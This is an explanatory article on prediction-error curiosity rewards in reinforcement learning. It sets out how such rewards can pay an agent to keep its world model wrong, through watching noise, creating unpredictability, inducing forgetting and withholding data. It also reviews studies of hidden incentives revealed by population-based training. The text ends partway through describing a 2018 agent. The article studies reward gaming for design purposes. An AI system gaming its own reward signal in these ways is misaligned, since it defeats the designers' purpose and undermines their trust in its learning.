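# Curiosity rewards that pay an agent for keeping its world model wrong

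## Agents rewarded for their own prediction errors

A curiosity reward is one that a learning agent receives for encountering something it failed to predict. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and shifts towards those that have brought it more reward, a number it receives after each step. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or how close a robot arm is to the object it should grasp. A curiosity reward comes from inside the agent. One part of the agent predicts what will happen next, and the size of the error becomes the reward. Researchers have built such agents since 1990, mostly to make them explore, but the scheme's inventor noticed early that it can reward an agent for having a predictor that stays wrong.

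### What happens at each step

The agent has two learned parts. The policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The world model, or predictor, predicts what the agent will observe next. Take a small robot with a camera, let loose in a kitchen. One step goes like this:

1. The policy picks an action from what the camera shows, say pushing a cupboard door.
2. The world model predicts what the camera will show after the push.
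3. The robot pushes, and the real image arrives.
4. The agent measures how far the prediction was from the image and pays out that distance as reward.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the world model on this same image, so that it would now predict the result of the push a little better.
6. Another learning algorithm adjusts the policy, so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.

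Practical systems often collect thousands of steps of experience before adjusting the world model or the policy, and some adjust the policy first. Either way, step 4 calculates the reward using the world model as it was before it learned from the new image.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this payment as

r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t, s_t is the state the agent is in, a_t is the action it takes, and θ_t is the world model at that moment. The letter e stands for the error of the model's prediction, and the upright bar means "given". In the oldest version, e is the straight-line distance between the predicted next state and the state s_{t+1} that in fact arrived. Other measures serve as well, such as the squared distance or, for a model that outputs probabilities, how improbable it had made the actual outcome. Any reward of this form is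 a prediction-error reward. It is one kind of intrinsic reward, which means a reward that the agent computes internally and that does not depend on success at an outside task.

The subscript t on θ matters because the reward for the same action can change as the world model changes. The same push on the same cupboard door can produce a large reward on Monday and almost none on Friday.

The learning algorithm does not train the policy to chase the next payment alone. The policy should maximise the expected discounted sum of all payments to come:

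J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its full value, so a policy can do well by accepting small errors now to reach large ones later. When there is also an outside task, designers add its reward to the intrinsic reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the total as the task reward plus η times the intrinsic reward, where η (eta) is a weight the designer can reduce during training.

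### Why pay for errors at all

Researchers usually reward an agent for its prediction errors because outside rewards are rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, includes a test in a maze of nine rooms built in the video game Doom. The agent gets a single point if it finds a vest in one of the rooms, and nothing otherwise. From the farthest room, the shortest route to the vest takes about 350 steps. An agent that starts out by moving at random will seldom reach it, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. A prediction-error reward gives the agent feedback at every step. It also tends to guide the agent somewhere useful, since its world model predicts badly in places it has rarely visited.

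A world model can also be useful in itself, because an agent can plan ahead by running it forward. Bhaskara and Wang note that a poor model's mistakes accumulate over the plan. Random exploration is a slow way to gather the data needed for a good model.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, built the first agents of this kind. In them, one neural network, the model, predicted the agent's inputs, and a second, the controller, received reward in proportion to the model's errors (*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber, 2010). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how he expected such a system to behave. The controller steers towards situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its errors shrink, and so does the reward. The controller then gets "bored", in his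 word, and moves on to something the model cannot yet predict. The design assumed that the model would improve wherever its error was high, an assumption Schmidhuber called optimistic in 2010. The 1991 paper had already proposed rewarding the controller for improvements in the model's predictions instead.

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues introduced the version that made the idea popular with deep neural networks, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). They worried about agents that see the world as images. No model will ever predict the exact position of every leaf on a tree in a breeze, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicted pixels has a lasting reason to stare at the tree. ICM instead measures error in features, a list of numbers that a network extracts from each image. The network is trained to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Recording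 the leaves doesn't help it identify the action, so the features can leave them out. The world model then predicts the next features, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction times a constant. With this reward and none from the game, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. ICM changes what the error e measures but still rewards the agent for being wrong, which is why Bhaskara and Wang class it as a case of the same 1990 reward.

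Error-based curiosity is still in use. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated robot arm that had a human-like hand and no task. Its policy earned one reward for images that the robot's vision network failed to reconstruct and another for movements whose results its world model failed to predict. Ten robots in parallel collected 4,000 steps at a time with the models held fixed, and then the system updated the policy, followed by the models. The researchers tested how well the vision network could reconstruct 3,000 images that they had generated separately. A robot that moved at random had 26 per cent more error than one rewarded for reconstruction error alone. Adding the world model's raw prediction error to the reward cut the error by a further 7 per cent.

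The best variant, which cut it by 14.5 per cent, rewarded the agent only for error above the level that a second predictor had learned to expect in the same situation. This correction was added because big movements produce big errors whether or not there is much to learn from them. In the sample runs shown, the raw-error reward did go with larger and jerkier motions. Using the world model's raw error as the only reward improved prediction by just 3.7 per cent over the reconstruction reward. That gain is uncertain, since repeat runs of two other variants differed by about 2 to 4 per cent.

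A second recent case, *Remember to be Curious* (2026), sends a simulated drone through 3D scans of real buildings. Its world model is a 3D reconstruction of the scene, which grows as the drone flies and can render the view it predicts from the next camera position. If the predicted view differs from the real one by more than a set threshold, the drone receives a fixed reward; otherwise it receives a small penalty. After training on this reward alone, the drone covered 56.5 per cent of the surfaces in unfamiliar buildings in 256 steps, compared with 52.7 per cent for the best competing method, which had a depth sensor. By 1,024 steps the two were nearly equal, at 74.9 and 74.6 per cent.

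### What an error consists of

Reducible error, which researchers also call epistemic error, comes from a lack of data, and more data removes it. For example, a guest in an unfamiliar house will guess wrong a few times about which switch works which lamp, but the errors stop once the guest has tried every switch.

Other errors come from randomness in the thing being predicted, so no amount of data removes them. These are called irreducible, or aleatoric, errors. For example, someone who has watched ten thousand dice throws can predict the next one no better than someone who has watched ten.

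Most prediction errors come partly from what the agent has yet to learn and partly from randomness that no predictor can remove. The noise floor of a transition (a state, an action and what follows from them) is the lowest average error that any predictor can reach there. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 5 grams too high or 5 grams too low, at random, every time. A cook who knows that a bag of flour weighs exactly 500 grams will still mispredict each reading by 5 grams, so the noise floor is 5 grams. A cook who thinks the bag weighs 520 grams will be off by 15 or 25 grams, or 20 on average, and learning the true weight would remove 15 of those 20. A prediction-error reward would reward the cook for all 20 grams of error, and would keep rewarding the remaining 5 after the cook had nothing left to learn about the flour.

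In practice, a world model may stop improving before it reaches the noise floor. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists two sources of error besides scarce data and randomness. The model may be unsuitable, for example because it is too small or lacks information it needs, or the learning algorithm may fail to find the best predictor the model can represent. These errors are reducible in principle, but not by the same model trained in the same way. Bhaskara and Wang estimate an error floor for each transition and subtract it from the reward. They accept that their estimate will include these errors as well as true noise, and consider this an advantage because it steers the agent towards what its own model can learn.

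Reducible error can return after training has removed it. People who move house and learn where the forks are in the new kitchen will open the wrong drawer when they visit the old one. Neural networks have a similar problem, called interference, in which training on one thing makes the network worse at another. This happens because the network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, so an adjustment made to improve its predictions about the new kitchen also changes its predictions about the old one.

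*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) measured something similar in a different kind of system, a model that answers questions about images, as it trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a set of validation problems rose, then levelled off after roughly 100 training steps. Over the same period, the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising, so losses increasingly cancelled out gains. Some of this rise could be luck, because a problem the model once solved by chance counts as a loss if it later gets it wrong. But while accuracy stayed flat, many of the model's answers were clearly still changing, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

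When a curious agent forgets a place, it can earn reward for seeing that place again, a consequence of forgetting that other learners don't face. *Remember to be Curious* reports agents that circle through the same spots and collect new reward for views their world model has lost. When the researchers limited the drone's reconstruction to the last 64 images, it stayed near its starting point. Because they imposed this forgetting by hand, the experiment is evidence about how forgetting affects exploration, but not about how often ordinary training causes it. Agents with an ICM world model and no lasting record of the scene did even worse, and ended up spinning on the spot or stuck against furniture and walls. That comparison isolates the effect of memory less well, since ICM differs from a 3D reconstruction in many other ways.

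### The policy picks the training data

In most of reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns rewards is fixed. A point in the Doom maze is worth the same on the first day of training as on the last, whatever the agent has done in the meantime. When the reward is prediction error, the agent's action a_t determines both where the agent will be next and which example the world model will train on. The action therefore shapes θ_{t+1}, on which every later reward depends. One way to write this down, which Caron and colleagues use for a related purpose, is to expand the state to include the agent's current beliefs about its world, so that an action can change those beliefs as well as the agent's location.

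The two learning algorithms also have opposing objectives. In ICM, the reward is the world model's training error multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts the world model to reduce this error and the policy to increase it. The policy also selects the world model's training data, so it is rewarded for selecting data that the world model predicts badly.

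## How a prediction-error reward pays for a model that stays wrong

Those opposing objectives do little harm as long as the agent can find large errors only by going somewhere new, where the model then learns. They become a problem when the agent can return to transitions it has already seen. Training that lowers the model's error on a transition also lowers the reward for every later visit, so an agent that will return loses future reward each time the model learns.

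### What a lesson costs

Suppose the agent goes through the same transition N times. Let e_1 be the error at the first visit, and let d_k be the amount by which training cuts the error between visit k and visit k+1. The error at any later visit is e_1 minus all the cuts up to then, so the total reward is

R = N e_1 − [ (N−1) d_1 + (N−2) d_2 + … + d_{N−1} ]

The first term is the reward the agent would get if the model learned nothing, and the bracket is the reward it loses because the model learns. Early cuts reduce the total most because they lower all the rewards that follow. Discounting makes this loss smaller, but it can still be large. If γ is 0.99 and the agent would have stayed at that transition for ever, a permanent cut of 1 reduces its discounted future reward by 99. If the agent never returns to that transition, the cut doesn't reduce its future reward at all.

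Bhaskara and Wang point out that the reward depends only on the current transition, so the agent has no incentive to collect data that would reduce errors elsewhere, and exploration can undo what the model learned earlier. In the formula, if training on other transitions raises the error on this one, d_k is negative and R goes up, so the agent gets more reward when it later returns to a transition that the model has become worse at predicting.

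In an invented example, a robot has ten steps, and at each one it can look around a kitchen or watch a screen of random noise. Switching between them uses no steps and carries no penalty, and rewards are not discounted. The robot's prediction error for the kitchen starts at 8 and halves with each visit, while its error for the screen is always 1.

| What the robot does | Total reward | Kitchen error afterwards |
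|---|---|---|
| Watches the screen for all ten steps | 10 | 8 |
| Looks around the kitchen for all ten steps | about 16 | less than 0.01 |
| Visits the kitchen four times, then watches the screen | 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 21 | 0.5 |
| Stays in a kitchen whose error never falls | 80 | 8 |

The robot's best policy earns 21 points. Fifteen of them come from four visits that cut the kitchen error from 8 to 0.5, so at first the reward works as its designers intended. The kitchen error is then lower than the screen's noise, so the robot leaves with an error of 0.5 remaining. Leaving after three visits earns the same total, because the fourth visit earns 1, the same as the screen.

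This robot has no way to keep the error at 8, as in the last row of the table. If it could stop the learning, it would earn 59 points more than the best policy does. Slowing the learning would also help. If the predictor lost only a quarter of its error at each visit, the robot could earn about 31 points.

The agent cannot switch off its model's training, but it chooses the data the model trains on. That gives it at least four ways to earn reward from a model that stays wrong, whether or not a real agent would learn to use them.

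### Watching noise

The simplest way for an agent to keep earning this reward is to watch something no model can learn to predict. The standard case is a television showing white noise, which provides reward indefinitely. The robot in the example watches such a screen for its last six steps. Its model does not get worse, but it learns nothing more about the kitchen because it receives no more data from there.

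Schmidhuber warned in 2010 that the error reward could prevent learning progress in this way, both with true randomness and with anything too complicated for the predictor to compute. Experiments have since confirmed this. In Bhaskara and Wang's simulated grid world, for instance, agents rewarded for raw error ended up with a less accurate model than agents rewarded for error above an estimated noise floor.

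### Making things unpredictable

An agent can create its own source of noise instead of finding one. For example, a robot that shakes a jar of dried beans gets a new arrangement every time, and its model can at best learn what an average arrangement looks like.

The features in ICM, the curiosity module described earlier, give limited protection here. Pathak and colleagues divide what an agent observes into things it can control, things it cannot control but which affect it, and everything else, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They want the features to leave out only the last group. The beans belong to the first group, and their movement helps the network identify that the robot shook the jar. The features only need to record that the beans moved for the network to do this, but they can also record where the beans ended up.

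*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) tests a closely similar reward, which deliberately favours confident errors. Two simulated agents moved around a circle, where they could cross each other, each other's "shadow" (a point at a fixed distance from the other agent) or a stationary object. Each agent had a predictor that guessed whether the next step would bring a crossing and gave its confidence, p. If the guess was right, the agent earned 1 − p. If it was wrong, the agent earned p raised to a power, so the most confident errors earned the most. The researchers compared this to designing an experiment to contradict a strong prediction.

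At first the agents earned most of their reward by reducing errors, but soon they earned it mainly by creating errors where the predictor was confident. Typically they would cross an object in a predictable way, move off and then return to it. Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor is limited in some way, so a policy can always find those limits.

Their predictors trained on new data after every 100-step episode, so the agents kept finding confident errors in models that were still learning. The result does not show that the agents slowed this learning. Each agent also interacted with another agent whose behaviour kept changing, which would make some errors recur whatever the first agent did. The evidence is even weaker for the plain error reward. The robot arm's jerky movements in the study by Zarifis and colleagues fit the idea, but the size of the movements alone could explain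 the errors.

### Choosing an order that makes the predictor forget

Interference is a third source of reward. The smallest predictor that shows this has a single weight, w, and predicts w in every situation. Suppose the correct value is +1 in situation A and −1 in situation B, and each visit sets w to the value just observed.

After a visit to A, w is +1 and the error at B is 2. The agent goes to B and receives a reward of 2. Training then sets w to −1, so the error at A becomes 2. By alternating between A and B, the agent receives 2 at every step forever. If it stayed in A, it would receive nothing after the first visit.

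The model doesn't improve. After every visit it is right about one situation and off by 2 in the other, so its mean error stays at 1. No other value of w would give a lower mean, because for any w between −1 and +1 the two errors add up to 2. But a predictor that remembered both observations and settled on their average, 0, would be off by 1 in each situation, and the agent would receive a reward of only 1 per step. Measured by squared error, alternation also harms the model, keeping its mean error at 2 when a weight of 0 would lower it to 1.

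This predictor forgets so badly because it cannot distinguish A from B. Now suppose that it partly can. Its input in each situation is a unit vector describing that situation, and its prediction is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, c, measures how similar the inputs are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Each visit makes the smallest change to the weights that removes the error in that situation.

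Suppose the predictor has just learned A and its error at B is ε. Correcting that error changes the prediction at A by c times ε, which makes A wrong by that amount. Correcting A then makes B wrong by c² times ε, and so on. The error shrinks by a factor of |c| at each visit, and the total reward is finite:

ε + |c| ε + c² ε + … = ε / (1 − |c|)

If the targets are again +1 and −1 and the weights start at zero, the total from the first visit onwards is 2 / (1 − c) for any c from 0 up to just under 1. The total is 2 when c is 0, 4 when c is 0.5, 20 when c is 0.9 and 200 when c is 0.99. As c approaches 1, the predictor loses the ability to tell A from B, and the result approaches that of the single weight, which is 2 per step forever. Similarity raises the total only because the targets conflict. If both targets were +1, the total would be 2 for every c in that range, because what the predictor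 learned in A would be partly right about B.

Here, alternating between A and B also trains the predictor, so its errors on both shrink towards zero. An agent that stayed in A would never have trained it on B. Interference prolongs the training, and the agent earns reward throughout.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models that learn a series of tasks, fitting each one perfectly without access to the others' data. After a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst when the angle between them is intermediate. After many repetitions, it is worst when the tasks are nearly aligned, as in the example with c close to 1. Some sequences of tasks cause the greatest possible forgetting. But if the agent revisits T tasks in a fixed cycle, forgetting after k visits is at most T²/√k in the paper's units,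 so it shrinks toward zero. This holds as long as some setting of the weights fits every task.

There is a limit on the reward as well. It follows from an equation in Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* Let w* be a setting of the weights that fits every task, and w_t the weights after visit t. By Pythagoras's theorem,

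‖w_t − w*‖² = ‖w_{t−1} − w*‖² − ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

where the double bars mean length. Each correction therefore reduces the squared distance to w* by the square of its own length. If each task is a single example whose input has length 1, the length of the correction equals the error that caused it. The squared errors, added up over all visits, can then never exceed the squared distance from the starting weights to w*. No ordering of the data can earn more than this from a squared-error reward. In the example with c at 0.9 the limit is 20, and alternation eventually earns all of it.

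An agent can earn reward forever only if these assumptions fail, for example because of noise or a predictor that cannot fit everything at once. Ordinary deep networks do not meet the assumptions either, although very wide ones behave approximately like linear models.

### How much real networks forget

Deep networks forget when their data change. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including regression, classification, generative modelling and reinforcement learning. In a small network that learned its classes one after another, forgetting rose sharply when the classes changed. They also proved that exact Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, does not forget. The agent therefore has this opportunity because practical systems learn approximately.

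Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether forgetting wears off with repetition. They trained an agent on a small navigation puzzle until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, then switched it to an empty grid until its success on the puzzle fell to 10 per cent or less, and repeated the cycle. In all ten runs the agent kept losing the skill and relearning it. It took longer to forget as training went on in six runs, but the cycle stayed fairly regular in the other four, so repetition does not always slow forgetting. The experiment measured forgetting in a policy, though, and a world model might behave differently.

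A language model in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) memorised six collections of text one after another. After the sixth, it had kept 19.3 per cent of its recall of the first and 58.4 per cent of its recall of the fifth. When half the training material at each new stage came from earlier collections, it kept 84.8 per cent of its recall of the first.

Forgetting can also restore a training signal, as *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* shows in a system with no curiosity reward. The system's learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and the problem contributes no reward signal if all of them are correct. The researchers retested problems that the model had solved on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks, about 21 per cent, the new attempts were a mixture of right and wrong, so those problems could drive learning again. Luck probably explains some of these cases, but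 in a controlled comparison, retention also suffered more the longer the researchers waited before returning to such problems, over delays of 5 to 40 training steps.

Mixing old data into new training is one countermeasure, and many curious agents already do it. Zarifis and colleagues, for example, update their robot's models on replayed experience. This should reduce the reward an agent can get from forgetting, but it does not eliminate it, because the designer has to keep the old data and the agent's policy decides what that data contains.

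In all of these studies the researchers or their software chose the order of the data, so none shows an agent arranging its data to make a predictor forget. The closest observation is in *Remember to be Curious*, where agents moved in circles and earned more reward because their predictor forgot, but the study does not show that their route caused the forgetting.

### Keeping useful data from the predictor

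An agent can also keep its prediction errors high by not looking at something that would reduce them. Suppose a machine repeatedly drops balls in the order red, red, blue, blue, and a counter on its side shows the position in the cycle, from 1 to 4. The world model predicts the next image from the current one and has no memory. If the agent stands where it can see both the balls and the counter, the model soon learns the pattern and the reward falls to zero. If it moves to where it can see only the balls, the model can't predict the next colour better than chance, because after either colour the next ball is equally likely to be red or blue. If a wrong colour counts as an error of 1, the agent earns half a point per ball on average for as long as it stays there.

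This model can't predict the colours from where the agent stands, but it could if the agent moved a step to the side. Whether an error is reducible can therefore depend on the policy. A model with a memory of the last two balls would also learn the pattern, without needing the counter.

The agent receives reward only for prediction errors it encounters, so it gets none from a room it never enters. Withholding data from its world model increases its reward when it can keep seeing effects while avoiding whatever would explain them.

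In ICM, the agent's choices also affect how the system measures error, because Pathak and colleagues train the feature network on data collected by the current policy. If new data change the features, the world model has to relearn how to predict them, and places it had mastered can produce reward again. If the features merely doubled in size and the predictions were off by the same proportion, the squared error would quadruple.

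Spoiling the features can also eliminate the reward. If an agent always takes the same action, the network can identify that action without looking at the images, and the features may end up containing nothing. The world model would predict such features perfectly, leaving no error to reward. These effects follow from the design of ICM, but Pathak and colleagues did not test whether a policy would exploit them.

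### The policy as the predictor's opponent

This fits how Schmidhuber has long described his own invention. *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) treats the controller, C, and the model, M, as players in a zero-sum game, where C maximises the quantity that M minimises: "The loss of M is the gain of C."

Schmidhuber meant it as a recommendation. An opponent that searches for the model's mistakes keeps supplying data from which the model can still learn. Generative adversarial networks, which he considers a special case of the same idea, show that such a contest can be productive. One network learns to make images that a second cannot tell from real ones, which makes the images more realistic. Schmidhuber calls error-based curiosity a fine strategy for exploring many deterministic worlds, but accepts that it can fail where there is randomness or where the model has too little computing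 power.

The mathematics of linear models gives this defence some support. Tsipory and colleagues studied a rule that always picks the task with the largest current error, as a curious agent would if it looked only one step ahead. In their experiments with 50 random regression and 50 image-classification tasks, this rule did better than a random order. Their equation suggests that this is because a large error causes a large correction, which moves the weights closer to a solution that fits all the tasks.

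Choosing the task with the largest error can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of tasks on which this happens when each task can appear only once. The final average loss stayed near or above an eighth of its maximum, however many tasks there were. A closely related rule, which picks the task that requires the largest change to the weights, avoids this failure when tasks can repeat. The two rules make the same choices when every task is a single example and all inputs have the same length. With repetition, the average loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the cube root of the number of visits. Repetition is the more relevant case because a curious agent can usually return to places. But the proof covers only an agent that looks one step ahead. An agent trained on a discounted sum of rewards might accept a small error now to keep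 a larger one for later, and the proof does not guarantee that its model would learn as quickly.

Whether the opponent helps also depends on which errors one counts. Tsipory and colleagues distinguish the average loss over all tasks from regret, which adds up the loss on each task just before the learner trains on it. A prediction-error reward likewise adds up errors measured before the model trains on them. The contest between policy and predictor is zero-sum in these errors, but not in how much the model learns about the world. The robot in the kitchen earned 15 points in four visits while its model learned almost everything there was to learn, whereas the agent in the one-weight example earned 2 points a step while its model made no lasting progress.

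With a single weight, half of the alternating agent's reward comes from a weakness in the predictor's learning rule. The agent gets 2 per step because the predictor always fits its latest observation and so is as wrong as possible about the next one. If the predictor kept w at 0, the agent would get exactly 1 per step whatever it did. An agent that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would get 1 per step on average for any w between −1 and +1. The reward with best play on both sides is therefore 1 per step.

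### Making the wrong side pay

Schmidhuber himself proposed a contest with different stakes in 1997. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution*, describes two modules that bet against each other, and his later papers call them the left brain and the right brain. Both choose experiments and both make predictions. A bet works as follows:

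1. A module suggests an experiment, which is a small program that may act on the world and then computes a result, such as yes or no, from what happens.
2. Each module predicts the result, and either may refuse to take part.
3. If the predictions differ and both modules accept the bet, the system runs the experiment.
4. The module that was wrong pays the one that was right.

This scheme removes the incentive to seek out noise. If the modules bet one point on a fair coin, each wins half the time and gains nothing on average, whereas a plain error reward would give half a point per toss. Schmidhuber also suggests deducting a little from both modules for each step of computation, so that betting on noise would produce a small average loss. The modules also gain nothing from a result they can both predict, because they have nothing to bet on. When both are confident but disagree, the module that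 predicts correctly can gain points until the other learns the answer.

The larger change is that the betting scheme penalizes a module for its own errors. A module that keeps losing can improve its predictions or refuse the bet, whereas the predictor in the 1990 design has to accept whatever data the controller sends.

Each module still has an incentive to keep its opponent wrong, because the winner gets more reward the longer the other stays confident and mistaken. Schmidhuber says that each has an incentive to lure the other into experiments that will surprise it. Forgetting would make this easier, since a module that had forgotten an earlier result could lose the same bet twice. In 2019 he wrote that catastrophic forgetting is presumably better handled by PowerPlay, his later framework, which searches for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve and adds the solution to a growing repertoire.

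## Whether training leads an agent to act on the incentive

An agent might be able to earn more reward by keeping its predictor wrong, yet never learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden. For example, a classifier would score better if it fitted the answers in its test set, but designers normally keep the test set out of training, so training cannot find that solution.

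Arithmetic can show that the incentive is present for a curious agent, as it did for the one-weight predictor and the agent that alternates between situations A and B. Whether the incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Determining whether the agent pursues it requires observing the agent's behavior, which can mislead in both directions. An agent may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small, its training is too short or it is unlucky. It may also damage its predictor by accident while collecting reward unrelated to the damage.

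### What reveals the incentive to a learning algorithm

Some behaviors that leave the model wrong require no foresight. An agent that considers only its next reward will watch noise if the noise produces the largest available error. It will also alternate between A and B, because after each visit the error is larger in the other place.

Foresight matters when the agent has to give up reward now to keep its predictor wrong for later. Suppose a boiler in the robot's kitchen switches on and off by a timetable on the wall. The robot has never seen the timetable, so looking at it produces an error of 3, once. After that, its world model predicts the boiler perfectly and the reward is zero. If the robot never looks, the boiler produces an average error of 1 at every step. Looking is worth 3, and not looking is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The two are equal at γ = 2/3. At γ =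 0.5, not looking is worth only 2, so the best policy is to read the timetable. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 100, so the best policy is never to read it. Designers choose a longer horizon so that the agent will cross dull places to reach interesting ones, but here it also increases the value of not reading the timetable.

A high γ is not enough to make an agent learn to act on this incentive. The algorithm must also connect the glance at the timetable with the reward that disappears afterwards, and common training schedules can break that connection. For example, the robot arm of Zarifis and colleagues collects batches with its models held fixed. In such a batch, the boiler would stay surprising after the glance, so an algorithm that added up rewards only within the batch would credit the glance with 3 points without subtracting the reward lost later. Many algorithms add an estimate of the reward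 still to come after the batch, but the estimate can include the loss only if its inputs show that the world model is about to learn the timetable.

When several robots share one world model, a robot's own restraint has even less effect on its reward, because even if it looks away, it still loses the reward when another robot looks.

The policy also needs information about what the predictor has learned. In most designs, it receives the camera image but no information about the world model's weights. The same view of the boiler may earn 1 point or none, and a policy that cannot distinguish these cases learns an average. A memory of having seen the timetable would be enough to distinguish them. Sometimes the agent's location is enough. With the one-weight predictor, an agent standing in A has just trained the predictor on A, so the error must be in B.

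*CURIO* (2026), a method for training language models further on a single hard problem, links the two parts more directly. Its predictor reads the internal representations of the same model that earns the curiosity bonus, so a change in that model can change the prediction error even if the text it writes stays the same. The paper compares this design with versions that used frozen representations, on six discovery tasks. The comparison covers how well each version served discovery, so it doesn't show whether training ever leads the model to exploit the link.

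Finally, an outer loop may select among whole learners, each with its own policy and predictor. Suppose someone ran several versions of the kitchen robot from the earlier table, with predictors that learned at different speeds, and kept the one with the highest curiosity reward. They would keep the one whose predictor learned nothing, even if none of the policies had any foresight. Ranking the learners by their success at an outside task, or by their accuracy on fixed test data, would remove this selection pressure.

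### Two tests with short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues tested how the choice of learning algorithm reveals a hidden incentive. In both of their tests, a learner could improve its future results by accepting a worse result now in order to change the data it would receive later. The learner was supposed to ignore this possibility, and it failed the test if it acted on it.

In the supervised test, a program predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for the current round is always zero for both. But if its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number has no variance in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the next round's by the other number's whole variance. If that variance is above 0.25, a predictor that minimized total error across rounds would predict just over 0.5.

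The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round and subtracts one point from the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is the better choice at any discount factor above 0.5. The discount factor in this test is 0, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect, and cooperation counts as failure.

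With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, weights included, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this method added, learners in large populations often failed, even though each learner's objective had not changed. Failure was more likely when T was smaller.

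Selection over long intervals could reward far-sighted behaviour, but agents also cooperated when T was 1 and selection used scores from a single round. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how. Five agents cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 in that round, and the selection step copies it over another agent. In the next round the original defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was a defection. One round later its copy does too. The cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors. Selection can penalise defection using only current scores because an agent's score partly depends on what the same policy did a round earlier.

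Control experiments separated the two explanations. When the outer loop was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that added up rewards over T steps, the agent cooperated only when T was above 1, as expected if the longer view caused it. Experiments with Q-learning showed that correlation can be enough without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. An agent that mostly repeats itself mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time despite a discount factor of 0. These runs started with cooperation as the previous move and one artificial memory of mutual defection. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

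The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the benefit of its sacrifice. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent in a population of ten with T = 1.

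Context swapping did not work in the third experiment, a simulated news site where showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and could attract some types of user and drive others away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. This extra change appeared only when the recommender was more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

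### What carries over to curious agents

None of these learners had a curiosity reward, and the predictor in the supervised test was scored on accuracy. The consequences of each action passed through a simple switch in the environment, whereas in a curious agent they pass through the training of a neural network, which is much harder to steer. The failure rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often curious agents would spoil their predictors.

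The experiments show that a short horizon is an unreliable way to hide an incentive, because adding an outer loop can reveal it while the reward stays the same. In the news site experiment, only the more accurate recommenders showed the effect, which is a slight reason not to be reassured when weak agents don't show it.

Context swapping would have to be changed before it could help here, because a curious agent that carried its world model from room to room would also carry the benefit of having spoiled it. The designer would have to separate the policy from the predictor, for example by rewarding each policy for the errors of a world model trained on other agents' data. A policy would then no longer gain reward by spoiling its own model. But the reward would also stop falling as the agent explored, and that fall is supposed to make the agent move on.

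### An agent that sought its own errors

In 2018, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, in *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents*, built an agent that lacks several of the obstacles described above. It looks up to 40 steps ahead, and it has a separate network, the self-model, whose only job is to predict how large the world model's errors will be. The agent lives in a simulated room ten metres square, where it can turn, move and push objects within two metres. At each step it does the following:

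1. The self-model takes the last two images and a set of possible actions.
2. For each action, it predicts the world model's error at each of the next T steps.
3. The agent adds up the predicted errors and picks an action at random, with a strong preference for those with a high total.
4. Both networks train on what happens.

In the main version, the world model infers the agent's action from the images before and after it. In a second version, the world model predicts future features, as ICM does.

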